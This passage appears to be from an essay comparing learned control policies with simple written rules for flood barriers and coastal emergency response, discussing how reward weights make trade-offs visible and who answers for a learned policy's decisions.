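Rijkswaterstaat lowered the closing level in 2007 and 2018 by changing a number, and everyone could see what the change meant. The owner of a learned controller has to change its goal or its training examples and retrain it. Training can be quick, taking 35 minutes for FIDLAR's Manager and about an hour for the Danish controller, but people can find out what the change has done only by testing the result.

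As Kristjansen and colleagues raised the weight for keeping the fjord at a safe level, boats tended to wait longer, and in the worst cases a boat waited more than 40 minutes. An official who asked only for a safer fjord would have got these longer waits as well. The researchers rightly call the choice of weights "a political matter", but few politicians could tell from a list of weights which boats would wait.

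The weights given to different harms can also make a choice more open. Sano, Casagrande and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coastal Emergency Response under Extreme Water Levels*, trained a policy to choose emergency measures at the Lido of Venice. They counted an hour of needless evacuation as one-fifth as bad as an hour in a flooded area. Residents could argue about that figure, whereas the similar comparison behind a closing level of 3 metres is hidden.

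Samuel's own draughts program learned from experience and came to play better than he did. He could still say that it had no will and that people had given it its goal, but not that he had chosen its moves or written a rule from which another person could easily predict them. If a learned policy closed the Maeslant barrier, Rijkswaterstaat would likewise not have written the rule for closing it, so it would have to answer for the policy's goal, data, limits and tests instead.

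At the Lido, a simple written rule did about as well as a learned policy. Sano and colleagues left the alert and the general evacuation to fixed triggers and let the policy decide the other measures, giving it a goal but no thresholds. In 18 past storms, the policy left residents in flooded areas for an average of 262 person-hours per storm, compared with 308 under the written rule, a difference within the margin of uncertainty. The rule did slightly better when forecasts were uncertain. It told the duty officer to put out sandbags once when the 12-hour forecast reached 120 centimetres, an instruction that takes a minute to learn. A computer had picked the rule from 300 candidates by testing them on other storms.
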